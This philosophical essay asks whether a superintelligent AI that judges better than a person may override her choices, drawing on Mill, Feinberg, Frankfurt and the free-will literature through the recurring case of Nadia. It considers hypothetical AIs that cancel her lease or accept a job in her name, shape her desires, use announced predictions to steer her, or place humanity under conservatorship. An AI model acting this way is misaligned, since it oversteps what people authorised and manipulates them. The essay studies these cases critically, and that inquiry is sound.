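Mill's separate argument from individuality does not depend on who knows best. Mill writes that people exercise judgement, discriminating feeling and even moral preference "only in making a choice", and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who lets others choose his plan of life needs only an ape's power of imitation, while someone who chooses it himself has to observe, foresee, weigh his options and hold to his decision.

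Mill gave three reasons not to follow a custom blindly. The experience behind it may be too narrow, or people may have misinterpreted that experience. The custom may be sound for most people but not suit a particular person. And even if it is sound and suits him, following it merely because it is the custom does nothing to develop him. The first two objections would not apply to advice from a superintelligence that knew Nadia thoroughly, but the third would still apply if she followed the advice only because it came from the AI.

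Mill then imagines machines in human form that build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try cases and even say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to replace even the people of his own day with them, although he considers those people poor specimens of what human nature can become. He cares about what sort of people do the work as well as whether it gets done.

Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, calls this the "moral muscles" argument. It survives the stipulation, because a coach can't build his pupil's muscles by lifting the weights for her, however much he knows about weightlifting. But it supports something more limited than sovereignty. A good coach also catches the bar when it is about to crush someone. Similarly, an AI could leave Nadia thousands of decisions, including some she will get wrong and learn from, and step in only when a mistake would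 ruin her. If it cancelled one lease, she would lose very little practice. The argument is therefore strong against an AI that runs her whole life, but it doesn't establish her authority over any one decision.

Mill might reply that people differ too much for anyone else to design their lives. He says a man can't get a coat or boots to fit him unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and a life is harder to fit than a coat. That is a good reason not to impose one pattern on everyone, but a superintelligence might be able to fit a life to each person, as a very good tailor fits a coat. To rule this out, Mill needs his further remark that a person's own way of arranging his life is best simply "because it is his own mode". With that remark, he moves from arguing that choosing is good for people to something closer to a claim about what belongs to them.

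### Deciding what to want

Suppose Nadia has two job offers in her new city. A small publisher would pay her badly to translate novels, and a law firm would pay her well to translate contracts. She has met both sets of colleagues and knows the salaries, hours and prospects. Neither job seems better overall, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, any small improvement to one would settle the matter, yet when the law firm adds £500 a year, she is just as undecided.

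The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options *on a par*. In an article for the New Statesman (2021), she argues that many choices between careers are like this, and that people sometimes create values as they choose. One person gives up fancy meals to make full use of her artistic talents, while another accepts a life of drudgery for a big house and garden. On Chang's view, neither has to be wrong about how much money matters compared with satisfying work, because the answer is partly up to each of them.

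Nadia takes the job with the publisher. Over the next year she stops looking at expensive kitchens, gets angry about other people's bad translations, and turns the law firm down when it asks again. If someone asks why she chose the publisher, she says that she cares more about books than about money. This is true now, but it wasn't when she chose, because she cared about both and had not settled how much each should count. If an AI had reported beforehand that she preferred the publisher, it would have reported a preference that she formed only by choosing.

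In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Oxford's student newspaper, Chang explains that when the reasons a person has been given run out, she can commit herself to one option, and the commitment gives her further reasons in its favour. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* contrasts committing with drifting. Someone who drifts into a relationship with Harry has chosen to be with him, but he remains on a par with Tom and Dick. If she commits herself to Harry, he becomes the best person for her to spend her life with. Nadia could likewise have drifted to the publisher because its letter was on top of the pile, and she would then have chosen without settling what she cared about.

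Some philosophers doubt that parity exists. They would say that one job was slightly better for Nadia and she couldn't tell, or that "better overall" is too vague to settle which job was better. If one job was better, a superintelligence might be able to tell her which. Chang's account therefore protects Nadia's authority only if the reasons really don't settle the choice, and the fact that the choice feels hard isn't enough to show that.

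In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, a summary of his book on self-knowledge, Moran (2004) offers an argument that does not need parity. He distinguishes *theoretical* questions about one's own mind, such as "What was I about to do?", which a person answers by discovering an intention she already had, from *deliberative* ones, such as "What am I going to do now?", which she answers by deciding. Beliefs work in a similar way. When someone asks Nadia whether she believes it will rain, she normally looks at the sky rather than examining her own past behaviour. Moran calls such an answer an *avowal*. In giving it, she assumes authority over what she believes and responsibility for it.

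Suppose an AI that has listened to Nadia for years tells her that she believes her sister looks down on her. The AI may well be right. But Nadia might accept this only as she would accept a blood test result, as a fact about her that an expert has found. To hold the belief as her own, she would have to think about her sister and conclude that it is true. More accurate reports about herself would not do this for her, so the AI can know better than Nadia what she believes without taking over her authority to make up her own mind about her sister.

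In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes an addict who craves a drug but wants that craving not to move him to act. Both desires occur in him, but he has sided with the second, so when the craving wins he can say that it overpowered him. Feinberg's milder example is a drinker who badly wants to refuse another glass and despairs as he accepts it. Yudkowsky's safeguard of asking people which of their desires to count fits such cases, because endorsing a desire is something the drinker does.

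It is less clear how much of people's wanting works like this. Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, objects that Moran's model can apply to desire only if a person already has some other way of knowing her desires. This seems right about simple appetites, since Nadia can list everything good about soup without finding out whether she is hungry. Frankfurt himself later stressed that people can't choose much of what they care about most, and few parents could decide to stop loving a child. Nadia also discovered her need for quiet at night rather than choosing it. The authorship argument therefore gives her little special authority over the courtyard flat, but considerably more over the choice between novels and contracts.

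### Predicting the choice as well

A defender of the AI can reply that a good enough model would predict both what a person will want and how she will form that want. On Monday the AI could predict that Nadia will choose the publisher on Friday and come to love the work. Whether her choice would still be free is a separate question, so we can assume here that it would be and that the prediction is correct.

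The prediction is about a preference Nadia will have after she commits herself. If the AI accepts the publisher's offer for her on Monday, she never makes Friday's decision. The AI then needs another prediction, about how Nadia will respond to a job someone else chose for her. She might resent the job, drift along in it, or commit herself to it later. The AI may be able to predict that too, but it can't justify its action by saying it gave her what she already wanted.

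This supports the refusal less than it may seem. People do commit themselves to lives they didn't choose, such as a family farm or an arranged marriage, and some come to care about them deeply. Nadia could become the author of her love of translation after the AI had chosen that work for her. But she might also have become devoted to contracts, and the AI could have placed her at the law firm on equally good evidence that she would end up content. As with Teresa and her vows, predicting later approval doesn't settle which option to choose. If the prediction supports both, the AI has to choose for some other reason, and that reason won't be Nadia's until she decides.

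Knowing the prediction could also be a burden. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler has to be realistic about his record, but he is also responsible for what he does tonight. If an AI tells him there is an 80 per cent chance that he will gamble tonight, he can ignore the warning and pretend that his past doesn't affect him. He can also treat the prediction as settling the question, as though he were waiting to see what somebody else would do. Moran thinks that each of these responses looks like an evasion from the point of view of the other. The prediction is useful if it leads the gambler to leave his money with a friend, but he still has to decide whether to gamble.

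Even if this argument succeeds, Moran's "authority" is only the standing to settle what one thinks or intends, which does not imply that others must wait until one has done so. A surgeon cannot wait for an unconscious patient to deliberate, and a creditor need not wait for a debtor to make up his mind. The refusal therefore needs a claim about Nadia's rights to establish that an AI may not act before she has decided.

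### A domain of one's own

Feinberg defended such a right more thoroughly than anyone else, first in lectures at Notre Dame and then in *Harm to Self* (*The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law Volume 3*), which reused much of the lectures. He models a person's authority on that of a sovereign state, which has complete authority within its territory. Each adult's domain includes her body, privacy, property and at least her major life decisions, such as what to study, which career to enter, and whether to marry or have children. A foreign fishing boat in a state's waters infringes its sovereignty less seriously than jet fighters over its capital, but both infringe it, and other countries may not excuse the boat's intrusion by the size of its catch.

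He distinguishes four ways of relating this right to the person's own good, and they have very different consequences when an AI knows what is good for her better than she does.

| How her right relates to her good | What an AI that judges better may do |
|---|---|
| The right exists only because it serves her good | Override her whenever that would serve her better |
| Interference always harms her more than it helps | Never override her, unless it finds an exception |
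| The right does not depend on her good and comes first | Advise her, but not override her |
| Both count and neither has priority | Override her if the gain is large enough |

Feinberg reads Mill as usually holding the first view and occasionally the second. He says that Mill could not show that interference *always* does more harm than it prevents. A superintelligence would be well placed to find the exceptions. Feinberg prefers the third view. He writes that "there must be a right to err" if people are to rule themselves at all.

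Feinberg asks readers who find this absurd to imagine being the person overruled. If they had made a factual mistake, they would welcome being corrected. But if the dispute was about which risks to run, or what to sacrifice for a cause, they would not want someone else's values to replace their own, even if those values were better. People who later regret a choice may still not wish that someone had forcibly prevented it. Feinberg admits that he can't prove the doctrine, and hopes only that readers will recognise it in attitudes they already hold, especially about themselves. This is a modest foundation, but rival views about basic rights don't obviously have a better one.

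His comparison with states also leads to an argument against siding with one part of a person. A state may cross a border to save a minority that its neighbour is trying to exterminate, because the minority's members are persons with rights. A person's desires and organs are not persons and have no rights, so nobody may invade her life to rescue them. If an AI sides with the part of Fred that condemns hatred over the part that wants Steve dead, it can justify this as protecting Steve but not as liberating an oppressed part of Fred.

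Feinberg also opposes forcing people to have more options. He imagines a man dragged against his will out of a police state and into a liberal democracy. The man gains much more freedom of action, but his rescuers have violated his sovereignty. An AI that preserved people's agency perfectly, as Mitelut and colleagues wanted, could still violate that sovereignty by refusing to let an adult give up options she no longer wanted.

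### How absolute is the right?

Arneson rejects the third view in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. He argues that any right can protect something important or something tiny. A man falling from a tall building has a right not to be shot for target practice by someone in an upper window, even though he has only a couple of seconds to live. Similarly, a law requiring seat belts and a theocracy that dictates every important choice both interfere with people for their own good, but the seat belt law interferes far less. Arneson thinks it is "fanaticism" to insist on the right when a small interference would prevent an enormous harm.

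Feinberg could reply that seat belts lie outside the domain of personal sovereignty. He suggests that anyone who wants to permit seat-belt laws should narrow that domain to critical life-decisions rather than weigh sovereignty against convenience. This handles seat belts, but not cases where the AI foresees an enormous loss from a critical decision. Someone who can't face two days of pain might refuse an operation that would give her forty good years. Feinberg would leave the decision with her, while Arneson would see a great deal to gain from overriding her and would at least ask how much control over her life she would lose.

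Arneson's objection is convincing against a right that nothing can outweigh, but much weaker against the second claim of the refusal. Even on his view, the size of the harm is what might justify interference, and the AI's better judgement is only a way of finding out about it. If Nadia stands to lose very little, a right that can be outweighed still protects her from even the most accurate judge. The fourth claim is more vulnerable to the objection. Someone who overrides a right for a sufficient reason may owe an explanation or an apology without having acted wrongly overall, so an override that prevents a catastrophe might be justified.

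Feinberg's position is less strict than the comparison with fighter jets suggests. Arneson explains that Feinberg was mainly concerned with criminal law and would have let a government tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. He also protected only choices that are *voluntary enough*. A choice becomes less voluntary if the person acts under duress, is wrong about an important fact, reasons badly, is too upset to think clearly, or hasn't considered the matter carefully. The greater and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be. Feinberg accepts *soft paternalism*, which is intervening when a choice falls below this standard. Intervening when the choice is voluntary enough is *hard paternalism*.

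By Feinberg's standard, Nadia's signature on the river lease was not very voluntary, because she was embarrassed and ill-informed. He could allow a helper to delay the lease, and probably even to cancel it if there was no time to tell her, since this would protect her from a choice that was hardly hers. That reasoning would not permit the helper to sign her up for the courtyard flat, because that choice would not be hers at all.

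An AI could stretch this permission very far. Every human is badly informed and reasons poorly compared with a superintelligence, so if its knowledge set the standard, no human choice would be voluntary enough, and soft paternalism would permit interference with any of them. The standard must therefore be one that ordinary adults can meet, based on what people can reasonably find out and how carefully they can reasonably think. Feinberg's phrase allows such a standard but does not require it.

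One restriction does bear directly on extrapolation. Arneson imagines young adults who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, although they know that older smokers regret having started. On Feinberg's view, the later regret does not make the present choice less voluntary, and the present self has authority over the future one. So a prediction that Nadia will think differently at fifty may be excellent advice, but it does not override what she chooses now.

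### Can a true judgement be an insult?

Other philosophers think paternalism is wrong because of the attitude behind it. In "Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation" (2000), Seana Shiffrin describes a paternalist as someone who substitutes her own judgement or agency for another person's, on a matter legitimately under that person's control, because she regards her own as superior. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), emphasises a negative judgement about the other person's ability to advance his own interests. Quong argues that acting on that judgement treats adults as if they lacked the capacity to plan and pursue a good life, and so lowers their moral status.

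This is easy to recognise between two adults of similar ability. If Nadia's sister rang the letting agent behind her back, she would be implying, probably falsely, that Nadia couldn't manage her own affairs. Nadia does judge worse than a superintelligence, but so do her sister, the letting agent and everyone else, so the estimate doesn't single her out. A chess player isn't insulted when a computer finds a better move. As critics of Quong have pointed out, it is hard to see how acting on a well-supported belief about someone's abilities could be wrong just because of the belief's content.

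Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, adds that Quong's account makes impossible demands if people also have a duty to reduce wrongdoing. It would be especially strange to require an AI not to form low estimates of human judgement, because the estimates would be accurate and the AI would need them to give useful advice. Quong's definition also leaves out cases in which the person merely lacks information. Someone who hands Fred box B because Fred can't see inside the boxes need not think badly of his ability to choose, so one of the simplest cases of replacing a person's choice lacks the insult Quong describes.

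A person can object to being overruled by a better judge even when she accepts his opinion of her. Suppose a grandmaster watching two beginners in a park reaches over and moves White's bishop to the winning square. His opinion of White's play is correct, and she may even agree with it, but she can still object because it was her game. She objects to what he did with his opinion, and her objection would be just as strong if he had told her he greatly admired her. Shiffrin's account can explain this because it specifies that the matter is legitimately under the other person's control. But that condition depends on a domain like Feinberg's, so the insult does not independently justify one.

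Fox (2019) thinks the search for a distinctive insult has misled people. He says paternalists act out of care, which may partly excuse them even when they interfere without good reason, but that they often defeat their own purpose by undermining the status of the person they care about. On his account, paternalism can lack *recognition respect*, which means giving proper weight to someone's standing as a person and is different from having a high opinion of her abilities. A superintelligence could accurately rate Nadia's judgement as very poor and still give her decision its proper weight, much as a lawyer follows a competent client's instruction after advising against it.

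### The patient who refuses treatment

Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, applies the idea of respect to AI systems that learn people's preferences in order to satisfy them. She criticises a design by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the AI pursues people's objectives but is uncertain what they are, so it has a reason to ask. Wright thinks this design misunderstands what it means for a person to have an objective. Following Immanuel Kant, she argues that people's rights depend on their ability to act on moral principle, not just to find efficient ways to satisfy their inclinations.

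Wright considers a patient who refuses a treatment that would be good for her overall because she fears the pain. On an economist's model of choice, Wright says, her refusal can only be a mistake that better information would correct. A Kantian can give a more familiar explanation: the patient knows she ought to have the treatment and is giving in to fear. An AI built on the economist's model may conclude that she "really wants" the treatment and force or manipulate her into it. If she strongly objects to manipulation, the AI may refrain, but Wright thinks it would still treat her like a child who won't take her medicine.

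Wright would prefer an AI that assumes the patient wants to be happy and needs the treatment for that, but does not infer that she has willed the treatment. It would respect her refusal first, and then help her overcome her fear. The preference-satisfying AI might also help with her fear, but its aim would be to get her to accept the treatment, and it would value her agreement only because it led to a good result.

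This identifies a real fault in any system that treats "no" as a hidden "yes". Wright is probably too quick to attribute the fault to every preference-based design, since designers could give great weight to people's wish to decide for themselves. Her deeper complaint is that the AI would still value that wish as one preference among many, not for itself. This complaint would apply even if the patient noticed no difference, and the difference would matter in practice when other preferences became strong enough to outweigh the wish.

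Kantian designs also carry a risk. An AI that models people as rational agents might decide that the patient's fear is not part of her true will, then overrule her in the name of that will, which is the pattern Berlin described. Wright avoids this by denying that the patient has willed the treatment. Leaving her decision as it stands protects her, and an AI could do that without accepting the rest of Kant's theory.

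### Children, incapacity and harm to others

None of these accounts gives everyone authority over everything. Mill restricts his principle to people of full age with "the ordinary amount of understanding". Feinberg lets parents restrain a small child by force, and requires them to keep the child's important options open until he can choose among them. Feinberg also requires competence, which a very drunk person may lack for an evening. The authorship argument has similar limits, because an infant can't yet commit herself to a career, and someone with advanced dementia may no longer be able to.

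A superintelligence that wanted wider powers could try to classify all adults as children. Krook imagines a benevolent AI placing all of humanity under a conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone who can't manage her own affairs. Whether this follows from the exception depends on how one defines incapacity. If it means judging much worse than someone else available, the AI's arrival would make everyone incompetent without changing their abilities, but this wouldn't happen if it means falling below some minimum. Feinberg uses a minimum, and so does ordinary practice, since a patient keeps the right to refuse surgery when a more brilliant surgeon joins the hospital.

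The comparison with children also fails because parents' authority is supposed to end when the child grows up, and part of their job is to bring that about. Yudkowsky hopes that a CEV would likewise let humanity "grow up". But if the CEV's authority rested only on being wiser than people, growing up would not end that authority unless people became as wise as a superintelligence.

Mill's defence of personal sovereignty excluded what he called "backward states of society". He held that despotism over "barbarians" was legitimate if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. He spent most of his working life at the East India Company, which then governed much of India. His exemption could also justify rule by a superintelligence that meant to improve people and reliably succeeded. Someone who rejects such rule by an AI should reject Mill's exemption too, since the colonial rulers he had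 in mind also thought their subjects weren't ready to decide.

The remaining limit is harm to others. Mill would not punish a man merely for being drunk, but would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty. Feinberg describes a bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor every evening and goes to work fresh in the morning. His habit affects other people, since he spends less on other things, neglects his talents and makes his friends sad. Feinberg regards these effects as too indirect to take the drinking out of the bachelor's own domain.

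A superintelligence would make this boundary harder to hold. Mill set aside "merely contingent" harm and required definite damage, or a definite risk of it, to an individual or the public. If an AI could calculate that the bachelor's example would lead a particular colleague to start drinking in three years, the damage would look much more definite. With enough foresight, almost any private choice would turn out to affect somebody, and a personal domain defined by effects on others would shrink to nearly nothing. Mill's better test is whether someone has violated "a distinct and assignable obligation" to another person. The policeman has an obligation to the public to be sober on duty, but the bachelor has no such obligation to his colleague, however accurately someone has predicted what the colleague will do.

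## What free will adds to the argument

Personal sovereignty concerns who has the right to decide. Many people also fear that a machine able to predict or arrange everything Nadia does would leave her without free will. Whether they are right depends partly on what the machine does with its knowledge. Here are four ways it might treat her choice between the publisher and the law firm, all of which end with her translating novels.

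| | What the AI does | What happens on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | On Monday it predicts that she will choose the publisher, and tells nobody | She chooses the publisher |
| Acting first | On Monday it makes the same prediction and accepts the publisher's offer in her name | She has nothing left to choose |
| Standby | It wants her at the publisher, and will step in if she is about to choose the law firm | She chooses the publisher, and it never steps in |
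| Shaping | Over the past year it has changed what she cares about so that she will choose the publisher | She chooses the publisher, gladly |

The slogan about surrendering free will to AI covers all four, although they do very different things to her.

### Which kind of free will?

A handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out the traditional problem. Determinism is the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. If it is true, nobody could ever have acted otherwise, and if free will requires that ability, nobody has free will. *Hard determinists* accept this conclusion. *Libertarians* (unrelated to the political view of that name) think that people do have free will and that determinism is therefore false.

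*Compatibilists* think people could have free will even if determinism were true. Some say Nadia could have acted otherwise in the sense that matters, because she would have done so if she had wanted to. Others say she doesn't need to have been able to act otherwise, as long as she acts for reasons she understands and from motives she endorses.

Those who refuse don't have to settle this dispute, but their argument holds only if Nadia has free will now and the AI would take it away. According to hard determinists, she has none to lose. On the other two views, she loses some only if the AI changes how she chooses, what she can choose, or whether she chooses at all. Correctly predicting her choices does not, by itself, obviously change any of these.

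### Foreknowledge

Theologians faced this problem long before computers existed. In *Consolation of Philosophy*, which he wrote in prison around 524, Boethius complains to Philosophy, personified as a woman, that if God foresees everything and cannot be mistaken, whatever God foresees must happen. Because God foresees people's plans and wishes as well as their acts, he says, they cannot even want anything freely. A superintelligence with a detailed model of Nadia would have much the same kind of knowledge.

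Philosophy replies that foreseeing something does not make it happen, just as watching a man walk does not make him walk. If someone knows that the man is walking, then he must be walking, but this "must" means only that the knowledge implies the fact. *Free Will and God's Foreknowledge*, a summary of the last part of the book, distinguishes this conditional necessity from the absolute kind that would threaten freedom. Philosophy also says that God sees all of history at once, in an eternal present, so he isn't predicting anything. That would not help with an AI, which has to predict the future from what it knows at the time.

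The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* gives a modern version of Boethius's complaint, in which God believed yesterday that someone would answer the telephone at nine tomorrow morning. The argument is roughly that nobody can now change what God believed. Since God cannot be wrong, nobody can now change what follows from that belief, including that this person will answer. Someone who cannot do otherwise does not act freely, so this person will not answer freely. Philosophers generally agree that the conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who believes in both foreknowledge and freedom must reject a premise. Boethius and Thomas Aquinas denied that God's beliefs occur in time, and William of Ockham denied that the whole past is beyond anyone's power in the way the argument requires.

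The corresponding argument about an AI is much weaker, because an AI can be wrong. Suppose it has predicted ten thousand choices without a mistake. Nobody can change what it wrote down on Monday, but the prediction doesn't guarantee that Nadia will choose the publisher. If she chose the law firm, the AI would have made its first error.

Even if the AI *knows* what she will choose, it does not follow that she must choose it. Someone might object that it does, because nobody can know something false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and free will* (2004) raises this problem for any knower. It is necessarily true that if the AI knows she will choose the publisher, she will, because of what "know" means. But as Philosophy pointed out about the man walking, this does not imply that if the AI knows it, she will necessarily choose the publisher.

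A more serious worry is that the AI can predict what Nadia will do only because earlier causes have already settled it. If so, they would have settled it even in a world without computers. The prediction may reveal a problem with her freedom, but it doesn't create the problem, just as a heart scan doesn't create the disease it finds.

Even libertarians can accept that some free choices are predictable. Nadia's sister, for example, can predict that Nadia won't accept a job drowning kittens. The libertarian philosopher Robert Kane allows that a person can act freely even when her settled character means she could not have done otherwise, as long as she formed that character through earlier choices that were open. Libertarians would have more reason to worry if the AI also predicted all those earlier choices with near certainty. Yudkowsky doubts that it could. He thinks quantum events would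 prevent a perfect simulation of a person, however much computing power the AI had, and that it is almost certainly impossible to predict that someone will walk into a particular barbershop in five years.

### The man who would not be calculated

The spiteful narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864) finds no comfort in any of this. He is arguing with people such as the radical writer Nikolai Chernyshevsky, who held that human beings would behave well once they understood their true interests. The narrator imagines this view leading to a future in which science lists every human action in tables, like logarithms, and people live in a crystal palace where every question already has its answer. He predicts that some gentleman with a reactionary face will then suggest kicking the whole thing over so that people can live by their own foolish will again, and that he will find followers.

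The narrator thinks people would rather harm themselves than be piano keys played by the laws of nature. He expects someone to answer that science could calculate this rebellion too. In that case, he says, a man would go mad on purpose, to be rid of reason and get his way.

Suppose the AI tells Nadia on Thursday what it expects her to do, and she is in the underground man's mood. If it says she will choose the publisher, she will choose the law firm, and vice versa, so any prediction it tells her will be wrong. This doesn't show that she has free will, because a lamp could defeat predictions in the same way. An engineer could wire a lamp to switch off whenever a computer announces that it will be on, and to switch on whenever the computer announces that it will be off. The computer could never announce the lamp's state correctly, and nobody would take that as evidence that the lamp was free.

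The AI can still predict Nadia's choice if it keeps the prediction to itself. It knows how she would react to each announcement, so it can use her defiance to control her. If it wants her to choose the publisher, it only has to tell her that she will choose the law firm.

Let f(p) stand for what a person does after hearing the prediction p. An announced prediction comes true only if f(p) = p. If Nadia is defiant, no prediction comes true. If she firmly preferred the publisher, only that prediction would come true, because she would choose the publisher whatever the AI said. If she usually went along with the AI, either prediction would come true, and the AI would decide where she worked by choosing which one to announce. Deference is probably the most common of these reactions, given how readily people already change their opinions after talking to chatbots. Defiance offers some protection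 against deference, but Nadia is better off if the announcement makes no difference to her.

Going mad would not help much either, since a superintelligence might predict that too. If Nadia only wants to be unpredictable, she could let a quantum coin choose her job. No machine could know the result beforehand, but she would have less control over her career than if she had made a perfectly predictable decision.

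So defiance isn't proof of free will, and people don't become free by being unpredictable. But the underground man also has a better argument. He says that people want the *right* to desire even what is very stupid, and not to be bound to desire only what is sensible. This is Feinberg's right to err, stated more bitterly, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone can predict the choice. If Nadia has a right to choose the law firm out of pique, she has it even if the AI foresaw the pique. The narrator later declares that he doesn't believe a word of what he has written, but the argument doesn't depend on his sincerity.

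### Acting before she chooses

If the AI accepts the publisher's offer on Monday, Nadia never makes her choice on Friday, so the question of whether that choice was free doesn't arise. She keeps her capacity to choose and can still use it to decide what to have for lunch, but the AI has removed an important occasion for using it. Libertarians and compatibilists can agree about this, since both think that people exercise free will by choosing.

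In the online forum post *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, Nesov argues that even this need not take away people's agency. The laws of physics carry out everything Nadia does, and nobody thinks this makes her decisions unnecessary. Nesov thinks the same can be true of a superintelligence, even one that carries out her decisions without her knowledge. Agency requires influence over one's actions, and a person can keep that influence when something else gains influence too. The AI wrote to the publisher because Nadia would have chosen the publisher, and it would have written to the law firm if she had been going to choose that instead.

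Nadia would make different choices after different experiences, and a superintelligence could give her almost any experience. To address this difficulty, Nesov considers every life story she might have had. He discards stories in which something rewrites her brain, because the decisions that follow are no longer hers. He keeps, for example, stories that contain no superintelligence and stories in which she gradually learns to think better by gentle means. Her legitimate decisions are those that emerge from the remaining stories taken together. Someone still has to decide which stories count and how to combine them, and Nesov would mostly leave that to the versions of Nadia in those stories.

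Nesov compares this with running a computer program. An AI that interferes in the stories is no longer finding out what Nadia would decide, just as a computer that alters the calculation halfway through is no longer running that program. He concludes that a superintelligence cannot make people's decisions for them, or even help them very much, because with too much help the decisions would stop being theirs.

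This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a superintelligence would make human decisions pointless, because an AI can't follow Nadia's decisions unless there are some. But it is less reassuring for the actual Nadia, who has not decided anything. If the AI works out what happens in the stories by a shortcut, like the clerk who predicts the jury's verdict, nobody has weighed novels against money. If it runs the stories in full detail, somebody may have weighed them, but she is a copy of Nadia living inside a computation, perhaps with rights of her own. Yudkowsky hopes to avoid conscious simulations, though he worries that excluding them could bias the results.

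Nesov accepts that people in the world he describes might exist only in a superintelligence's imagination, although they might decide there that they wanted some other form. He admits that most readers may find this too transhumanist. One reader raised a more ordinary worry, that people who defer to an AI will lose skills such as controlling their urges. Nesov replied that he was claiming only that people need not become unnecessary. That is fair, but people can remain necessary in his sense and still get steadily worse at running their lives.

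CEV also acts on predicted decisions, and Yudkowsky tried to make it safe whichever theory of free will is true. He writes that if human moral judgement depends on a hidden power that no computer can match, the AI will find that it can't predict people's judgements, and the attempt will fail early and harmlessly.

This provision would work if free choices were wildly unpredictable. It would be less useful if choices were free in the libertarian sense but matched the AI's predictions nine times out of ten, because the AI might never notice a problem. CEV would also halt if it predicted that people did not want a machine to predict them, but this would hardly satisfy the underground man, since it would still depend on a prediction. A reader commenting on *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?*, another forum post, imagines an AI that limits its own ability to predict people out of respect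 for those who would be upset to think of their choices as predetermined. Such an AI could identify those people by asking them.

### An intervener who never intervenes

In the standby case, Nadia makes her own choice, but the AI would not have let her make a different one. People often excuse themselves by saying "I had no choice." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), such excuses seem to rely on the principle that people are morally responsible only for acts they could have avoided. If that principle is true, the AI seems to have made Nadia's choice less fully hers, even though it did nothing.

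Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that the principle is false. He began with a case in which Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat frightens Jones so much that he forgets his reasons and acts from terror, he is not responsible for what he does. But if he acts on his original decision, he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, even if he would otherwise have given in to the threat.

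A critic can say that Jones could still have defied the threat and suffered the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action and is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide on anything else, Black will change Jones's mind with a potion, by hypnosis, or by manipulating his brain directly. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt thinks Jones deserves exactly the same praise or blame as he would without Black. He adds in a footnote that a machine could take Black's place, so Nadia's AI hardly changes the example.

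Many libertarians are unconvinced. Black needs some sign that Jones is about to make a choice Black doesn't want, perhaps a twitch or a moment's hesitation. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, a set of teaching notes, describes their reply that Jones could have given that sign and so still had an alternative, if only a "flicker of freedom". The philosopher John Martin Fischer answered that the ability to give an involuntary sign, such as a blush, is too slight to explain why anyone is responsible.

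In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, Vihvelin thinks that much of the dispute comes from confusing two kinds of intervener. A *conditional* intervener waits until Jones begins to make the wrong choice. Jones can still begin it, just as a man who is happy to stay in a room, unaware that the door is locked, is free to try to leave even though he can't get out. A *counterfactual* intervener acts on an earlier sign, before Jones has begun to choose. Vihvelin rejects most philosophers' assumption that this leaves Jones no alternative at all.

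Vihvelin imagines betting on heads in a coin toss. Her friend Black can predict in the morning how the evening's toss will land. He tampers with the coin only if he foresees tails, to make it land heads. One morning he foresees heads, so he leaves the coin alone. It has an even chance of landing either way, and it lands heads. Vihvelin says she won fairly, because Black's willingness to cheat did not affect the coin. Over a hundred such evenings, the coin would land heads every time, and Black would tamper with it about fifty times. On each of the other evenings, it *could* have landed tails. In the same way, Nadia could have chosen the law firm on Friday, because the AI left her alone.

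This seems right about Friday, but Vihvelin also says that anyone who knew about Black would be crazy to go on betting. Nadia has a similar reason to object. Her choice on a particular day may be entirely free, but as long as the AI is standing by, she will never work at the law firm. Frankfurt himself says of Jones, "What action he performs is not up to him." The only thing up to Jones is whether he performs it on his own or because Black makes him.

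Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, says that Frankfurt's examples separate responsibility from control, and notes that someone can accept this and still think determinism rules out responsibility. The refusal is mainly about control, not about whether Nadia deserves blame for liking novels. She can be fully responsible for choosing the publisher even though the AI would not have let her work anywhere else. So a defender of the AI cannot use Frankfurt's example to show that she has lost nothing.

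### Changing what she wants

An AI that shapes Nadia's wants doesn't need to stand by on Friday. She will look at the two offers, find the publisher's far more attractive and accept it with pleasure. Even the defiant underground man has no defence against this, because he tells his opponents that he will follow them if they destroy his desires and show him something better.

In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), the philosopher Derk Pereboom uses cases of manipulation to argue against compatibilism. He describes four cases in which a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons.

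1. Neuroscientists made Plum and control him by something like radio. Just before he thinks about White, they press buttons that cause him to reason selfishly.
2. Neuroscientists made Plum and programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, but have not touched him since.
3. Plum is an ordinary man whose family and community trained him so rigorously as a child that he became selfish.
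4. Plum is an ordinary man in a world where determinism is true, and earlier causes have made him selfish.

In every version, Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions. He acts on a desire he endorses, he can respond to reasons, and nobody forces him against his will. Most people think he is not responsible in the first version. Pereboom argues that no difference between one version and the next affects Plum's responsibility, so he isn't responsible in the fourth either. Pereboom answers the objection that the neuroscientists' intentions make the difference by arguing that a machine formed by accident would excuse Plum just as much if it had the same effects.

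In Alfred Mele's example from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), a goddess called Diana knows everything about the deterministic universe she lives in. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, and places it in a woman called Mary. Without further intervention, the egg grows into Ernie, who thirty years later thinks carefully and does exactly what Diana planned. If Ernie did not act freely, it is hard to see why anyone else in a deterministic universe does, since earlier causes determine their actions too. Mele takes no side on whether compatibilism is true.

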